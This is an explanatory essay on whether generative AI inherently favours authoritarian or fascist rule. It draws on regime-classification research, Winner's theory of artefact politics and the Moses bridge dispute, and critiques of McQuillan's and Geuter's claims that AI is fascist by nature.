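# Does generative AI favour authoritarian rule? Surveillance, propaganda and the ownership of large models

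## What does it mean to call generative AI authoritarian or fascist?

Generative AI refers to computer models that learn from very large amounts of data and produce text, images, audio or video on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, these models have spread through offices, schools and government departments. Some critics say the technology lends itself to authoritarian or even fascist politics, because it makes mass surveillance cheap, produces tailored propaganda and concentrates power in a few companies. Others blame the companies and governments that build and deploy the models, and argue that people could own and use the same technology differently. The two sides often argue about different things, because "AI", "authoritarian" and "fascist" each have more than one meaning.

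### What a language model is

Most of the argument concerns the large language model (LLM), a generative model that reads and writes text. An LLM can also sort, summarise and translate, and these abilities may matter more than writing to a police force with a million intercepted messages. An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model has learned.

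Developers set the weights in two stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Compute" is the usual word for these chips and the data centres and electricity they need. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason people worry about concentrated power.

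Pre-training produces a base model that will continue almost any text in almost any tone. Post-training narrows that range. Developers show the model examples of the answers they want, then reward the responses that people prefer and penalise the rest. The company decides much of what the model will refuse and how it will handle politics at this stage. Whoever deploys the model can steer it again with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An operator might tell it to discuss only tax forms, or never to criticise a minister. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights.

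These layers matter when a chatbot praises a ruler, because the praise may come from the pre-training text, choices in post-training or one sentence in the system prompt. If it comes from the system prompt, it is hard to blame on the nature of the technology.

A developer's control over a model also depends on who has access to its weights. Many companies keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and cut customers off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. This applies whether the user is a secret police force or a dissident it is looking for.

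Predictive AI, such as facial recognition, is distinct from generative AI and is used to recognise, score or classify. Findings about predictive systems do not apply to generative ones without further argument, although the distinction is less clear now that an LLM can classify messages as well as write them.

### Authoritarian regimes and authoritarian practices

In comparative politics, an authoritarian regime is one that does not hold periodic free and fair elections. The best-known attempt to measure this is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, which sorts countries into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its rulers. An electoral autocracy holds them, but not freely or fairly. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, universal suffrage and reasonable freedom of speech and association. A liberal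 democracy also has a legislature and courts that can check the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one countries were so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be between 74 and 95.

The United States shows how much such a label can leave out. Nord and colleagues reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy in 2025. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and rests largely on the judgement of country experts. The US score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the later figure. The largest drops were in checks on the executive, the rule of law, and freedom of expression. The score for the conduct of elections hardly changed, partly because the experts assess it only in election years. The country is still a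 democracy by the election test, but that test does not show whether its government is doing something authoritarian.

Marlies Glasius, a professor of international relations at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *Taking off the blinkers* (Glasius, 2018) that "authoritarian" has come to mean only a lack of democracy, and that its use puts too much weight on elections and describes only whole states. She proposes looking instead at authoritarian practices, which she defines as organised patterns of action that stop people from holding those who control them to account, either by keeping information from them or by silencing them. A single political lie does not qualify, but repeated false claims by several officials on the same matter do, such as the claims by Donald Trump and his staff that millions of illegal migrants had voted in a US presidential election. Another example of an authoritarian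 practice is Hungary's 2010 media law, which let a government-controlled board impose prohibitive fines on broadcasters. Glasius (2018), in *What authoritarianism is … and is not*, explains that her aim was partly to separate real threats to democracy from interpretations coloured by left-liberal prejudice. A somewhat looser sense is also useful for AI, in which an act is authoritarian if it weakens accountability, pluralism or dissent, whether or not the state behind it is a democracy.

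Surveillance fits the strict definition only in part. In *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere*, Glasius and Michaelsen (2018) examine the mass data-gathering by the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They call the gathering itself illiberal, because it invaded privacy and so harmed the autonomy and dignity of individuals. They call its concealment authoritarian, because it kept Congress from holding the agency to account. In early 2013 a member of Congress asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He said no, "not wittingly", and later called this the "least untruthful" answer he could have given. The pressure on journalists was both illiberal and authoritarian. The British authorities held the partner of the reporter Glenn Greenwald at Heathrow for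 nine hours without a lawyer, and government agents looked on while *The Guardian* destroyed hard drives with copies of the files.

None of this was fascism by any usual definition. The programme ran under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, without a cult of either man, a party of militants or a plan to abolish elections. Newspapers published the story, Obama promised reforms, and a British court later found that the detention power conflicted with the European Convention on Human Rights when police used it against journalists and their sources. By the standard this example sets, a critic who shows that an AI model makes spying cheaper has shown an illiberal use. To call that use authoritarian in the strict sense, the critic must also show that the spying silences people or escapes oversight.

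### Fascism and technofascism

Scholars agree much less about how to define fascism. The historian Roger Griffin defines it by its central idea, "palingenetic ultranationalism", which is an extreme nationalism built on the myth that the nation will be born again. The historian Robert Paxton defines it by conduct: a mass party of nationalist militants, obsessed with decline and victimhood, works uneasily with traditional elites, abandons democratic liberties and pursues "internal cleansing and external expansion" through violence without legal or ethical restraint. A small circle of believers could count as fascist under Griffin's definition but not under Paxton's, which requires a mass party that acts on its beliefs.

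Christian Fuchs, a media theorist at Paderborn University who works in the Marxist tradition, thinks both definitions leave out the economy. In *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* (2026), he objects that they cannot explain why fascist movements often grow in economic crises or why business interests have had such close ties to them. His own definition combines the authority of a leader, nationalism, a division of the world into friends and enemies, and a militant patriarchy that idealises the soldier, and it requires terror against the people cast as enemies. It also includes fascism's function of turning anger away from class and capitalism and onto scapegoats. This answers his objection, but Fuchs also holds that a fascist society is necessarily a capitalist one. On his terms, a link between fascism and big business is therefore partly true by definition, so finding one is weaker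 evidence than it seems.

All three definitions include extreme nationalism, and Paxton and Fuchs also require organised violence. Fascism is therefore much narrower than authoritarianism. Fuchs makes the same distinction in digital politics. He uses "digital authoritarianism" for surveillance, censorship and control that undermine democracy under the claim of preserving it. Digital fascism is the use of digital media for propaganda, mobilisation and terror, with the aim of abolishing democracy.

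Technofascism is a newer and looser label, usually for an alliance of large technology companies with far-right or authoritarian politics. The case for it typically rests on facts like those Fuchs gathers about relations between Silicon Valley and Donald Trump. Elon Musk gave about $288 million to committees supporting Trump in the 2024 election, a fifth of what they received, and the heads of several technology companies praised the president's leadership at a White House dinner in September 2025. These facts are fair evidence of an alliance but weak evidence of fascism, since rich donors and flattering executives are found under many kinds of government, and they have no bearing on how a language model works.

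Palantir, a US data-analysis company, comes somewhat closer to the definitions. According to *Why we must look deeper than the 'Technofascism' label* (2026), an opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, critics apply the word "technofascism" to ideas associated with the company: technology should serve the nation first, hard power deserves praise, and weak pluralism is a danger. These ideas are plainly nationalist, but there is no mass movement, cult of the leader or terror against internal enemies, so the charge rests on a resemblance to fascism.

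### Use, tilt and essence

Someone who calls generative AI authoritarian may be making any of three claims, and they need very different evidence.

The use claim is that authoritarian actors use generative AI. Procurement records, leaked files, or an AI company's account of a customer it caught can settle it. One solid case is enough to prove it, though a claim that such use is common needs many. The use claim would fail if investigators searched where the traces ought to be and found none, or if the reported cases turned out to involve only predictive AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that one kind of use, manipulating people's beliefs, is documented in real-world cases but not yet widespread. That finding covers manipulators of every sort, so a reader still has to check who was behind each case.

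The tilt claim is that generative AI helps rulers and the already powerful more than it helps those who resist them. Examples of rulers using it cannot establish this, just as a list of dictators with telephones would not show that the telephone favours dictatorship. Testing the claim means comparing rulers' gains with their opponents' gains. Rulers' gains are whatever the technology adds to their capacity to watch, persuade and punish, beyond what informers, keyword filters and predictive AI already provided. Opponents' gains are whatever it adds to their capacity to inform themselves, organise, expose abuses and avoid detection. Most evidence covers only rulers' gains, so it leaves the question open.

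Nobody has a common unit for R and O. A workable substitute is an outcome that both sides are fighting over, such as whether protests win concessions or whether a ruler stays in office. Researchers can compare how that outcome changes where governments and citizens take up the technology with how it changes in similar places where they do not. If rulers became harder to challenge, that would support the claim; no change, or a change in the opponents' favour, would count against it. The answer could well differ between countries. For example, a state that controls the network and blocks foreign models shrinks O without improving its own tools.

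Political scientists describe a similar problem for the internet, the "digital dictator's dilemma", in which a ruler wants the benefits of the network without the freer speech that may come with it. Glasius and Michaelsen object that this reduces everything to one ruler's calculations and leaves out other actors, including companies. Their objection also applies to the tilt claim, because "the already powerful" includes the firms that own the models, and a technology could strengthen those firms against both governments and citizens.

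The essence claim is that generative AI is authoritarian or fascist by nature, whoever runs it. This is not absurd, since the political theorist Langdon Winner argued long ago that some technologies require particular arrangements of power, but it is very hard to prove. Its supporters have to identify a feature that every version of the technology must have, and show that this feature weakens accountability under every owner, purpose and law. To call the technology fascist, they would also have to tie the feature to ultranationalism and violence. A single well-documented model that a community built and governed accountably, without those effects, would be strong evidence against them. If they then reply that the technology only tends to favour authoritarianism or fascism, they have returned to the tilt claim. Proving a tilt would not prove the essence claim, because the tilt might come from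 the price of compute or from laws that let governments demand data, both of which can change.

Earlier media give some reason for caution about claims that a technology has an inherent political character. In 1970 the German writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger argued that decentralised media, in which every receiver is a potential transmitter, would serve emancipation. The internet has the features he listed, as Fuchs points out, and fascists organise on it. Fuchs, a leading theorist of digital fascism, concludes that communication technologies are not inherently democratic or fascist, though he does not consider them neutral either, because a society's conflicts shape the technologies it builds.

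The writers who come closest to calling the technology itself fascist are critical scholars and essayists on technology, among them Dan McQuillan, Jürgen Geuter and Mark Coeckelbergh. *Technofascism* (Coeckelbergh, 2026) finds features of fascism mirrored in digital technologies and their governance. Other critics on the left object mainly to who owns AI. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, who wrote *AI and the New Fascism* (re:publica, *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*, 2026), calls for democratic control of the AI industry, which would make little sense if the technology were fascist no matter who controlled it. Democracy researchers mostly study how AI is used and whether it favours authoritarian rule. Some AI developers also worry that it could favour such rule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance.

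Both defenders of the industry and people who sympathise with its critics resist these labels. The digital culture scholar Jill Walker Rettberg (2026), in *critical ai theory reading group technofascism*, describes a discussion of Coeckelbergh's paper at the University of Bergen in which several participants wanted clearer definitions of both fascism and AI. One asked about #MeToo and the Epstein files, where people had used digital technology against the powerful. Such examples challenge the view that digital technology is oppressive by nature. They are weaker evidence against the claim that generative AI tilts towards authoritarian rule, which allows for exceptions, and #MeToo at least is an example of social media, since it took off five years before ChatGPT.

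## Can a technology have politics of its own?

Anyone who claims that AI is authoritarian by nature has to explain how a machine could be political. The usual source for that explanation is Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which critics such as Jürgen Geuter now apply to generative AI.

Winner defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", and what people do within them. He criticises social scientists for often explaining a machine by the interests behind it and then neglecting the machine itself. He agrees that those interests shape technology, but he thinks the objects need study too, because they can be political in more than one way.

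### Designs that settle a dispute

Sometimes a design settles a matter that people would otherwise have fought over politically. Winner's famous example is the parkways of Long Island, where about 200 overpasses are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Winner writes that Moses ordered the low overpasses to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses. White people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, his showpiece park, while poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, could not take the parkway. Moses also vetoed a railway branch to the beach.

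Cyrus McCormick II's reaper works in Chicago is a clearer case of intent. In the mid-1880s he spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for the factory. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, but unskilled men could run them, and the skilled men had organised the union. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was finished.

A technology can favour one group over another without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved growers five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of the decade about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner knows of no one who calls this a plot. Agricultural research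 had favoured big farms for decades, and the harvester was a typical product of that research.

In each of these cases, someone could have built the technology differently, most easily at the beginning. Once people have invested money in a design and formed habits around it, they lose most of their original freedom to change it.

### Requiring a social order, or merely suiting it

Some writers make the stronger claim that certain technologies never offered this freedom, so whoever adopts them also adopts a form of political life. Winner distinguishes two versions of this claim, which are easy to confuse.

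A technology *requires* a social order if it cannot work without that order. Winner means practical necessity, as when a car requires wheels. A car without wheels is conceivable, but it can't be driven. A technology is *strongly compatible* with a social order if it works more easily there but can also work elsewhere. One working counterexample refutes a claim that a technology requires a social order, but only a comparison of many cases can test a claim of strong compatibility, because that claim is about what is easier or more usual.

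The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of a requirement. It is so lethal that as long as it exists it needs a rigid, centralised chain of command, closed to any influence that might make the chain unpredictable. His example of compatibility is solar power. Its advocates in the 1970s thought it suited a democratic and egalitarian society, because people can spread small installations widely and a town can understand and run its own, but they did not say it required democracy. Winner expected its effects to depend on the hardware and institutions built around it.

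He also separates conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society outside. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that workers in a cotton mill would still face strict discipline after a revolution had given them the mill, because the steam engine set the pace. Engels's claim is about life inside the mill, while the claim about solar power is about the wider society.

The atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command among the people who control it, but it does not require an authoritarian government. The United States, Britain and France have kept nuclear weapons for decades and continued to hold elections. Winner worried that the habits of command around the bomb could spread to the rest of the state, but a risk is much weaker than a requirement. Even if generative AI needed a strict hierarchy to run it, a critic would still have to show how that hierarchy would spread from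 the data centre to the government.

Winner describes one way this might happen. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium, which the industry could recycle as fuel and which terrorists could steal. To guard it, a government might use background checks, wiretaps and informers on ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. Russell Ayres, whose 1975 study Winner cites, thought that after a theft the case for turning the country upside down to recover it would be "overwhelming". A country could therefore move towards authoritarian rule after the first plant opens, through steps that each look reasonable at the time, even if no one wanted that outcome at the start.

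How much a technology requires also depends on how well it has to work. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways needed large managerial hierarchies because small family firms could not run them safely and reliably. Winner grants that many big systems are highly compatible with central control but leaves open whether they require it. He notes that others have cited worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence against Chandler. A railway has less room for workers' votes if its trains must never run late. Anyone who argues that AI requires big companies should therefore say in advance how good the AI has to be.

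### Did Moses build the bridges to keep people out?

Winner's bridges became a standard example in the study of technology despite limited evidence. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces Caro's account to two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, the engineer who, according to Caro, received the order from Moses. The other was with a regional planner who noticed the low bridges decades later, measured one with a yardstick and inferred the motive.

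Joerges could find no earlier source. He also notes that American parkways of the time almost always barred buses and trucks, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Higher bridges would have cost much more, and people without cars could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes. Joerges does not defend Moses's character, and calls him an "undemocratic scoundrel".

Later measurements gave Caro's side some support. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on the earlier Westchester County parkways he copied. The eastbound bridges on the Southern State had an average clearance of just 107.6 inches, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. The Washington Post reported that four of the parkway's bridges had less than eight feet of clearance, compared with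 one across the three Westchester parkways.

Moses therefore did more than follow custom, but lower bridges also cost less to build. The Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson, quoted in History News Network's *Fact Check*, says the landscape architect who led the design gave cost as the reason. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 timetable of daily summer buses from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. A racist motive remains plausible, mainly because of Shapiro's account, but it is unproven, and the bridges never closed the beach to people without cars.

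If the bridge story is false, Winner loses his neatest example but little else. The McCormick case rests on separate research, the harvester case does not require anyone to have intended harm, and the argument about the bomb does not depend on the bridges.

Joerges also objects more generally that the power of a built thing lies in the rights attached to it, such as who owns it and who may use it, and only rarely and trivially in its shape. The ban on buses supports him. But the low bridges are also a physical barrier. A bus full of high-school students once hit one on the Southern State Parkway, and buses still wouldn't fit under them if a legislature voted to lift the ban.

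### Neutral tools and easier uses

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, rejects the idea that objects have politics. Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what that person does. Objects cannot endorse anything. He can find numbers for the height of an overpass and the depth of its roadbed on the plan, but he sees no principled way to tell which number is racist. People also see different values in the same object. A university president sees a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a career step. Pitt accepts that engineers make value judgements when they weigh cost against safety, but people make such judgements in every decision, so he considers it trivial to call technology value-laden on those grounds.

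Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that a value can be present in a thing even if most people fail to notice it. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, and few passers-by give them a thought. He proposes a condition. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and has those features for no other good reason. This is a demanding condition, and Moses's bridges may well fail it, because cost and the look of a parkway are other reasons. (Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Caro's version is true.)

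His better answer to the charge of triviality is that a decision built in concrete outlasts the people who made it. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to wheelchair users, but to do so now the city would have to dig up much of it.

One can think that design matters without deciding where values reside. *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'*, a reply to Pitt, describes a gun with a two-part trigger that only adult-sized hands can work. People still do the killing, but the design makes it harder for a child to do so.

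The sociologist Jenny Davis has turned this middle position into a scale, which Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) summarise in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* On her scale, an artefact may "demand" or "refuse" an action, or more weakly "request", "encourage", "discourage" or "allow" it, and its effect can differ from person to person. Williams (2026) adds in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics* that a design which makes one use easy leaves others possible, but that people who don't resist it will mostly choose the easy one. The tilt claim about AI is an argument of this kind.

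### A camera, a bridge, a register and a language model

Pitt's view fits cameras fairly well, since the same camera can photograph a wedding or identify demonstrators. It fits film less well. Early colour film captured light skin in detail but flattened dark skin, and the standard card that laboratories used to calibrate colours showed a white woman. Even well-meaning photographers got poor pictures of Black sitters. Manufacturers could make better film, however, so this bias was not inherent in photography.

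The neutral view is harder to defend for a bridge. A low overpass lets cars through and blocks buses, whatever the driver wants. Pitt answers that manufacturers might respond with lower buses, which would let the passengers reach the beach. That is true, but somebody has to pay for the new buses. Still, the bridge doesn't require any particular social order, because an engineer can design a higher bridge.

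A national identity database comes closer to a requirement, since it needs some central authority to decide who goes into it, correct errors and settle disputes. That requirement is internal to the system, like the chain of command around the bomb, and a parliament and courts can oversee that authority. The political danger is that the database makes people easy to find, especially for a later government that did not build it. The danger also depends on the design. A system that logs every identity check creates a record of people's movements, whereas a card that proves someone's age without contacting the database does not.

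Training a leading language model takes a very large organisation, but one person with suitable hardware can run a finished open-weight model. Winner remarks that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. Training resembles the voyage and the finished model resembles the docked ship, so an argument about how companies train models does not automatically apply to the people who use them.

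A model also picks up biases from its training text. Williams describes how earlier language programs, which learned word associations from huge collections of text, placed "woman" near "nurse" and "secretary" and far from "president" and "CEO", without anyone having to plan it. The middle position suits the model best, because the same model can sort intercepted messages for the police or leaked documents for a newspaper, and some of its biases carry over to either job.

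A generative model also differs from a bridge in how long its built-in tendencies last. Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that the politics of social media algorithms are less settled than those of bridges, because the algorithms change constantly. A company can likewise alter a chatbot on its own servers overnight. A downloaded copy stays the same until whoever holds it retrains it, which is usually far cheaper than rebuilding an overpass.

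### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Critics who distrust the stated aims of AI companies often quote the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". It comes from Stafford Beer, a British theorist of cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. According to the encyclopedia article *Stafford Beer*, he used it to express the common observation that a system's purpose in practice often conflicts with its official one.

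The maxim fits McCormick's foundry well. The machines' official purpose was to make castings, but in practice they made bad ones and broke a union.

The maxim works much less well where a system does several things at once. A railway carries passengers and wakes the people who live beside the line, and by the maxim both are its purposes. To identify the real one, an observer has to ask what the people in charge would do if an effect disappeared. A railway company would be glad to lose the noise. McCormick put up with costly, inferior castings for three years and abandoned the machines once the union had gone. This is good evidence about purpose, but it is evidence of what McCormick wanted, and the maxim was supposed to make that question unnecessary. The maxim is still useful as advice on where to start looking, but it fails as a definition of purpose.

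The answer also depends on what the observer counts as part of the system. A Long Island bridge by itself carries one road over another. The bridge together with the ban on buses and the veto on the railway branch keeps many people without cars away from the beach. If the summer buses from Flushing are included, the arrangement lengthens their journey rather than preventing it. All three descriptions can be accurate, and each gives the system a different purpose. Similarly, a language model combined with a police force and its intercepts may well be a system of repression. That conclusion applies to one deployment, and a critic who extends it to generative AI as a whole has to explain why the newspaper with the leaked documents is excluded.

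### A test for requirement and compatibility

A more useful test starts from Winner's distinction and needs no theory of purpose. The test is whether some version of the technology could meet a fixed standard of performance under a different owner, such as a university, a cooperative or an elected council. If none could, the technology requires the kind of owner it has. The bomb is such a strong example because it needs a chain of command whoever owns it.

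An alternative can be possible but too expensive to be practical. Small growers in California could in principle have shared a harvester or kept picking by hand, but machine harvesting saved a few dollars a ton, which helped to drive most of them out. For AI, the comparison should include how much an alternative costs, how much worse it performs and who would have to accept the difference. A large cost supports the tilt claim, but the tilt is towards whoever can pay.

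Some alternatives to central control start well but gradually return to it. Ayres feared this for plutonium, where each security scare would strengthen the case for central power. A cooperative that trains its own model might later need chips or investment from the companies it meant to avoid, or a government might demand access to its users' messages. Comparing countries helps to find the cause. If such projects return to central control under very different laws and kinds of funding, the properties of the technology are probably the cause. If they do so only where public money runs out or the law gives the police free access, the remedy is to change budgets and legislation.

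## Why do some critics call generative AI fascist in itself?

The essence claim comes from a handful of critics on the left, and they don't all mean it equally literally. Dan McQuillan, who teaches creative and social computing at Goldsmiths in London, published *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Jürgen Geuter, a German technology critic who writes as "tante", made the claim more bluntly in his 2026 essay *AI as a Fascist Artifact*. Neither of them sets it out as a formal argument, but their points combine into one with six premises:

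1. A machine-learning model reduces people and their work to numbers, and loses the context that explains them (conceptual).
2. Institutions use such models to sort people, and shut some of them out without giving reasons they can contest (empirical).
3. In a crisis, these institutions will treat the people they have shut out as disposable (empirical, and a forecast).
4. Nobody can build a capable generative model without taking other people's work and concentrating power in a few owners (empirical, and a claim of necessity).
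5. Those owners can decide what counts as true (empirical).
6. A technology that must do these things is fascist (conceptual).

The claim about building a capable model matters most because it is the only one about what the technology must be like. Without it, the other claims could all be true of how institutions use AI today, but they would support only the use claim or the tilt claim. The conceptual premises need a different kind of scrutiny because data cannot show what the word "fascist" ought to mean.

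### From sorting to disposability

In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, an article adapted from his book, McQuillan (2022) begins with how a classifier works. It turns records about people into numbers and draws a decision boundary through them, separating, say, safe patients from risky ones. Each person's position depends on correlations in other people's records, so the classification leaves out the reasons for anyone's situation. Bureaucracies already work with categories, and McQuillan thinks this is why AI appeals to them, especially when budgets are shrinking and officials want to separate "deserving" from "undeserving" claimants.

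One of his examples is NarxCare, a system that scores American patients on their risk of overdosing on opioids. Some people scored badly because they had bought drugs for sick pets, which vets prescribe in the owner's name. The system has also treated past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction. Hospitals and doctors have refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to use databases of this kind or face professional sanctions.

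McQuillan calls this an "algorithmic state of exception", adapting an idea of Carl Schmitt, a legal theorist and Nazi Party member who held that the sovereign may suspend the law for the public good. A risk score can have the force of law without being law, and the patient may never learn that it exists.

The harm in the NarxCare case is real, and a hidden score that nobody can appeal against does weaken accountability. But legislators made the databases compulsory, and they could also give patients a right to see and correct their scores. McQuillan's own prototype for the state of exception is the US no-fly list. A leaked government guide to the list says that "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts are not necessary", so officials could already ground people on suspicion alone. Machine learning may spread this practice to many more people, which would be a good reason to worry that it favours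 authoritarian rule, but the practice did not begin with machine learning.

Stürmer and Carrigan, who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, make a similar objection. They praise McQuillan's explanations of machine learning and take his concern for vulnerable groups seriously, but find the link to fascism "more tenuous" because he rarely goes beyond a critique of bureaucracy that was familiar in the twentieth century. Bureaucracies that use paper forms can also reduce people to cases, so this critique is not specific to AI.

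McQuillan argues that sorting gets worse in a crisis. He borrows the term "necropolitics" from the philosopher Achille Mbembe, who uses it for state power that decides who will live and who may be left to die. McQuillan's main evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. During the first wave, UK guidelines classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail", which lowered their priority for ventilators, and some local doctors sent disabled people blanket do-not-resuscitate notices.

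This is strong evidence about what a state may do under pressure, but it is hardly evidence about AI, because people wrote the guidelines and sent the notices. McQuillan himself reports that none of the hundreds of AI tools built for Covid-19 made any real difference. To support his forecast, he would need a case in which a model changed who received care from what doctors and officials would have decided without it.

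McQuillan also notes that Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed correlation and regression, were eugenicists, and he fears that machine learning will reunite these methods with ideas of racial superiority. The history is accurate, but people can use the methods without sharing their inventors' aims. McQuillan himself relies on statistics when he cites an estimate linking the first years of British austerity to 120,000 excess deaths.

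Stürmer and Carrigan do find one original idea in the book, that AI amplifies the social contradictions that "fascism will claim to solve". On this account, an automated benefits system might leave people poorer and angrier, and a fascist party might then recruit them. The reviewers point out that this makes the link between fascism and the technology external and dependent on events. They add that McQuillan doesn't develop the idea. It would be worth testing, for example by comparing support for far-right parties in similar districts that automated their welfare offices at different times. A positive result would be evidence about the effects of a welfare policy, and a government could reverse that policy.

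### What happens when the sorter is a language model?

NarxCare, like most of McQuillan's early examples, is predictive AI, but he has since extended the argument to LLMs. His *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* describes how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk ran for the Trump administration, set out to review all 76,000 Department of Veterans Affairs contracts within 30 days. By the second day it had a tool, an ordinary LLM with a system prompt. The prompt told the model to class contracts that directly supported patient care as "NOT munchable" and those for diversity, equity and inclusion as "MUNCHABLE", meaning fit to cancel.

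McQuillan objects that an LLM "literally understands nothing and actively erases context and relationality". His point about context is more plausible if he means social context, as he seems to. For example, a nurse would know that her hospital ward depends on a particular contract, even if the contract's text doesn't say so. The point would be wrong about context within a text, because an LLM interprets each word using the words around it, which is how it tells a river bank from a savings bank.

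DOGE's staff supplied the politics in this example by writing the sentence about diversity programmes, and the model could have applied the opposite instruction too. The LLM made the purge faster. Officials could not have reviewed that many contracts properly in a month, and a slower purge would have given them, the courts and Congress more time to object. This supports the tilt claim, at least where a government wants to act before anyone can stop it. It does little to support the essence claim, because a hospital union could use the same model to look for wasteful consultancy contracts.

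McQuillan is inconsistent about how much he blames the technology. He writes that the wider transformation "isn't driven by tech itself" but by the collapse of the existing order, yet later in the same article he calls the far right's technologies "innately anti-worker, anti-democratic, and racially supremacist". His preprint *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) treats AI as a sign of deeper changes. If the causes lie in the economy and the state, it is unclear what "innately" adds.

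### Decomputing

McQuillan's remedy is "decomputing", which he defines as degrowth (the movement against economic growth as a goal) combined with a critical politics of technology. AI depends on scale because it needs huge amounts of data, chips and electricity. He thinks centralised states are easy to replace with AI because they too depend on scale and abstraction. He wants local assemblies to oppose new data centres directly, without appealing to authorities he considers captured. Councils of workers, parents or activists would also examine new tools and ask, for instance, how each affects relations between people. A European "sovereign AI" would not satisfy him because it would have the same scale and serve the same kind of state.

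In a sympathetic review of *Resisting AI*, Nathan Schneider doubts that councils would work. He calls the record of popular assemblies against large platforms and authoritarian states "tragically meager". The closest thing he could find to a major victory over corporate AI was the Writers Guild of America strike, which he credits to old-fashioned trade unionism. The strike also casts some doubt on the view that AI is innately anti-worker, since a union fought over the technology and came out ahead. Employers may well still use AI to weaken unions, as McCormick used his moulding machines.

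Schneider also notes that McQuillan's book ends by allowing that AI could be part of a better society if it replaced "optimization with commonization", so that it served common needs under common control. The 2022 article ends with a similar hope of turning existing computers into "a machinery of the commons". According to Schneider, McQuillan is reluctant to go on calling the result AI. This is a problem for the essence claim, because if a model that a community governs well no longer counts as AI, no example could show that AI is not fascist. The claim would then be true only because of how its author uses the word.

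### Can anyone build a capable model on other terms?

Geuter, unlike McQuillan, claims that AI is necessarily fascist. *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, a reply to him on the blog flyingpenguin, reports that he puts AI, like the atom bomb, in Winner's category of technologies that require a particular social order. He gives his reason most clearly in an earlier essay, *Acting ethically in an imperfect world* (February 2026), where he argues that capable LLMs require developers to disregard the consent of the people whose work they train on. Presumably no developer could ask millions of writers one at a time. If building any capable model starts with this act of domination, a later change of owner can't undo it.

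Geuter wrote the earlier essay in response to Cory Doctorow, a novelist and prominent critic of technology companies. Doctorow had mentioned that he checks his posts for typos with a language model run through Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. He expected objections. *A Critique Of A Critique* (Hähnel, 2026) quotes a passage in which Doctorow calls "purity culture" a trap that reduces politics to personal consumption. He compares the refusal to use LLMs to the Nazis' rejection of Einstein's work as "Jewish science", which was foolish partly because Einstein was right.

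The comparison with Einstein is weak, because a physicist can use relativity without taking anything from anyone, while a company that trains a new model on scraped text takes people's work again. Doctorow's case for using a model to catch his own typos is stronger, since running an existing model doesn't take any more of people's work and need not involve paying the developer. *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world* (2026), another reply to Geuter from the left, treats LLMs as means of production, the Marxist term for things like factories and machines, and argues that people should reclaim them. By this argument, the wrong done to writers is a reason to take the models away from the companies. Geuter thinks the models are not worth reclaiming, because domination was part of how they were made.

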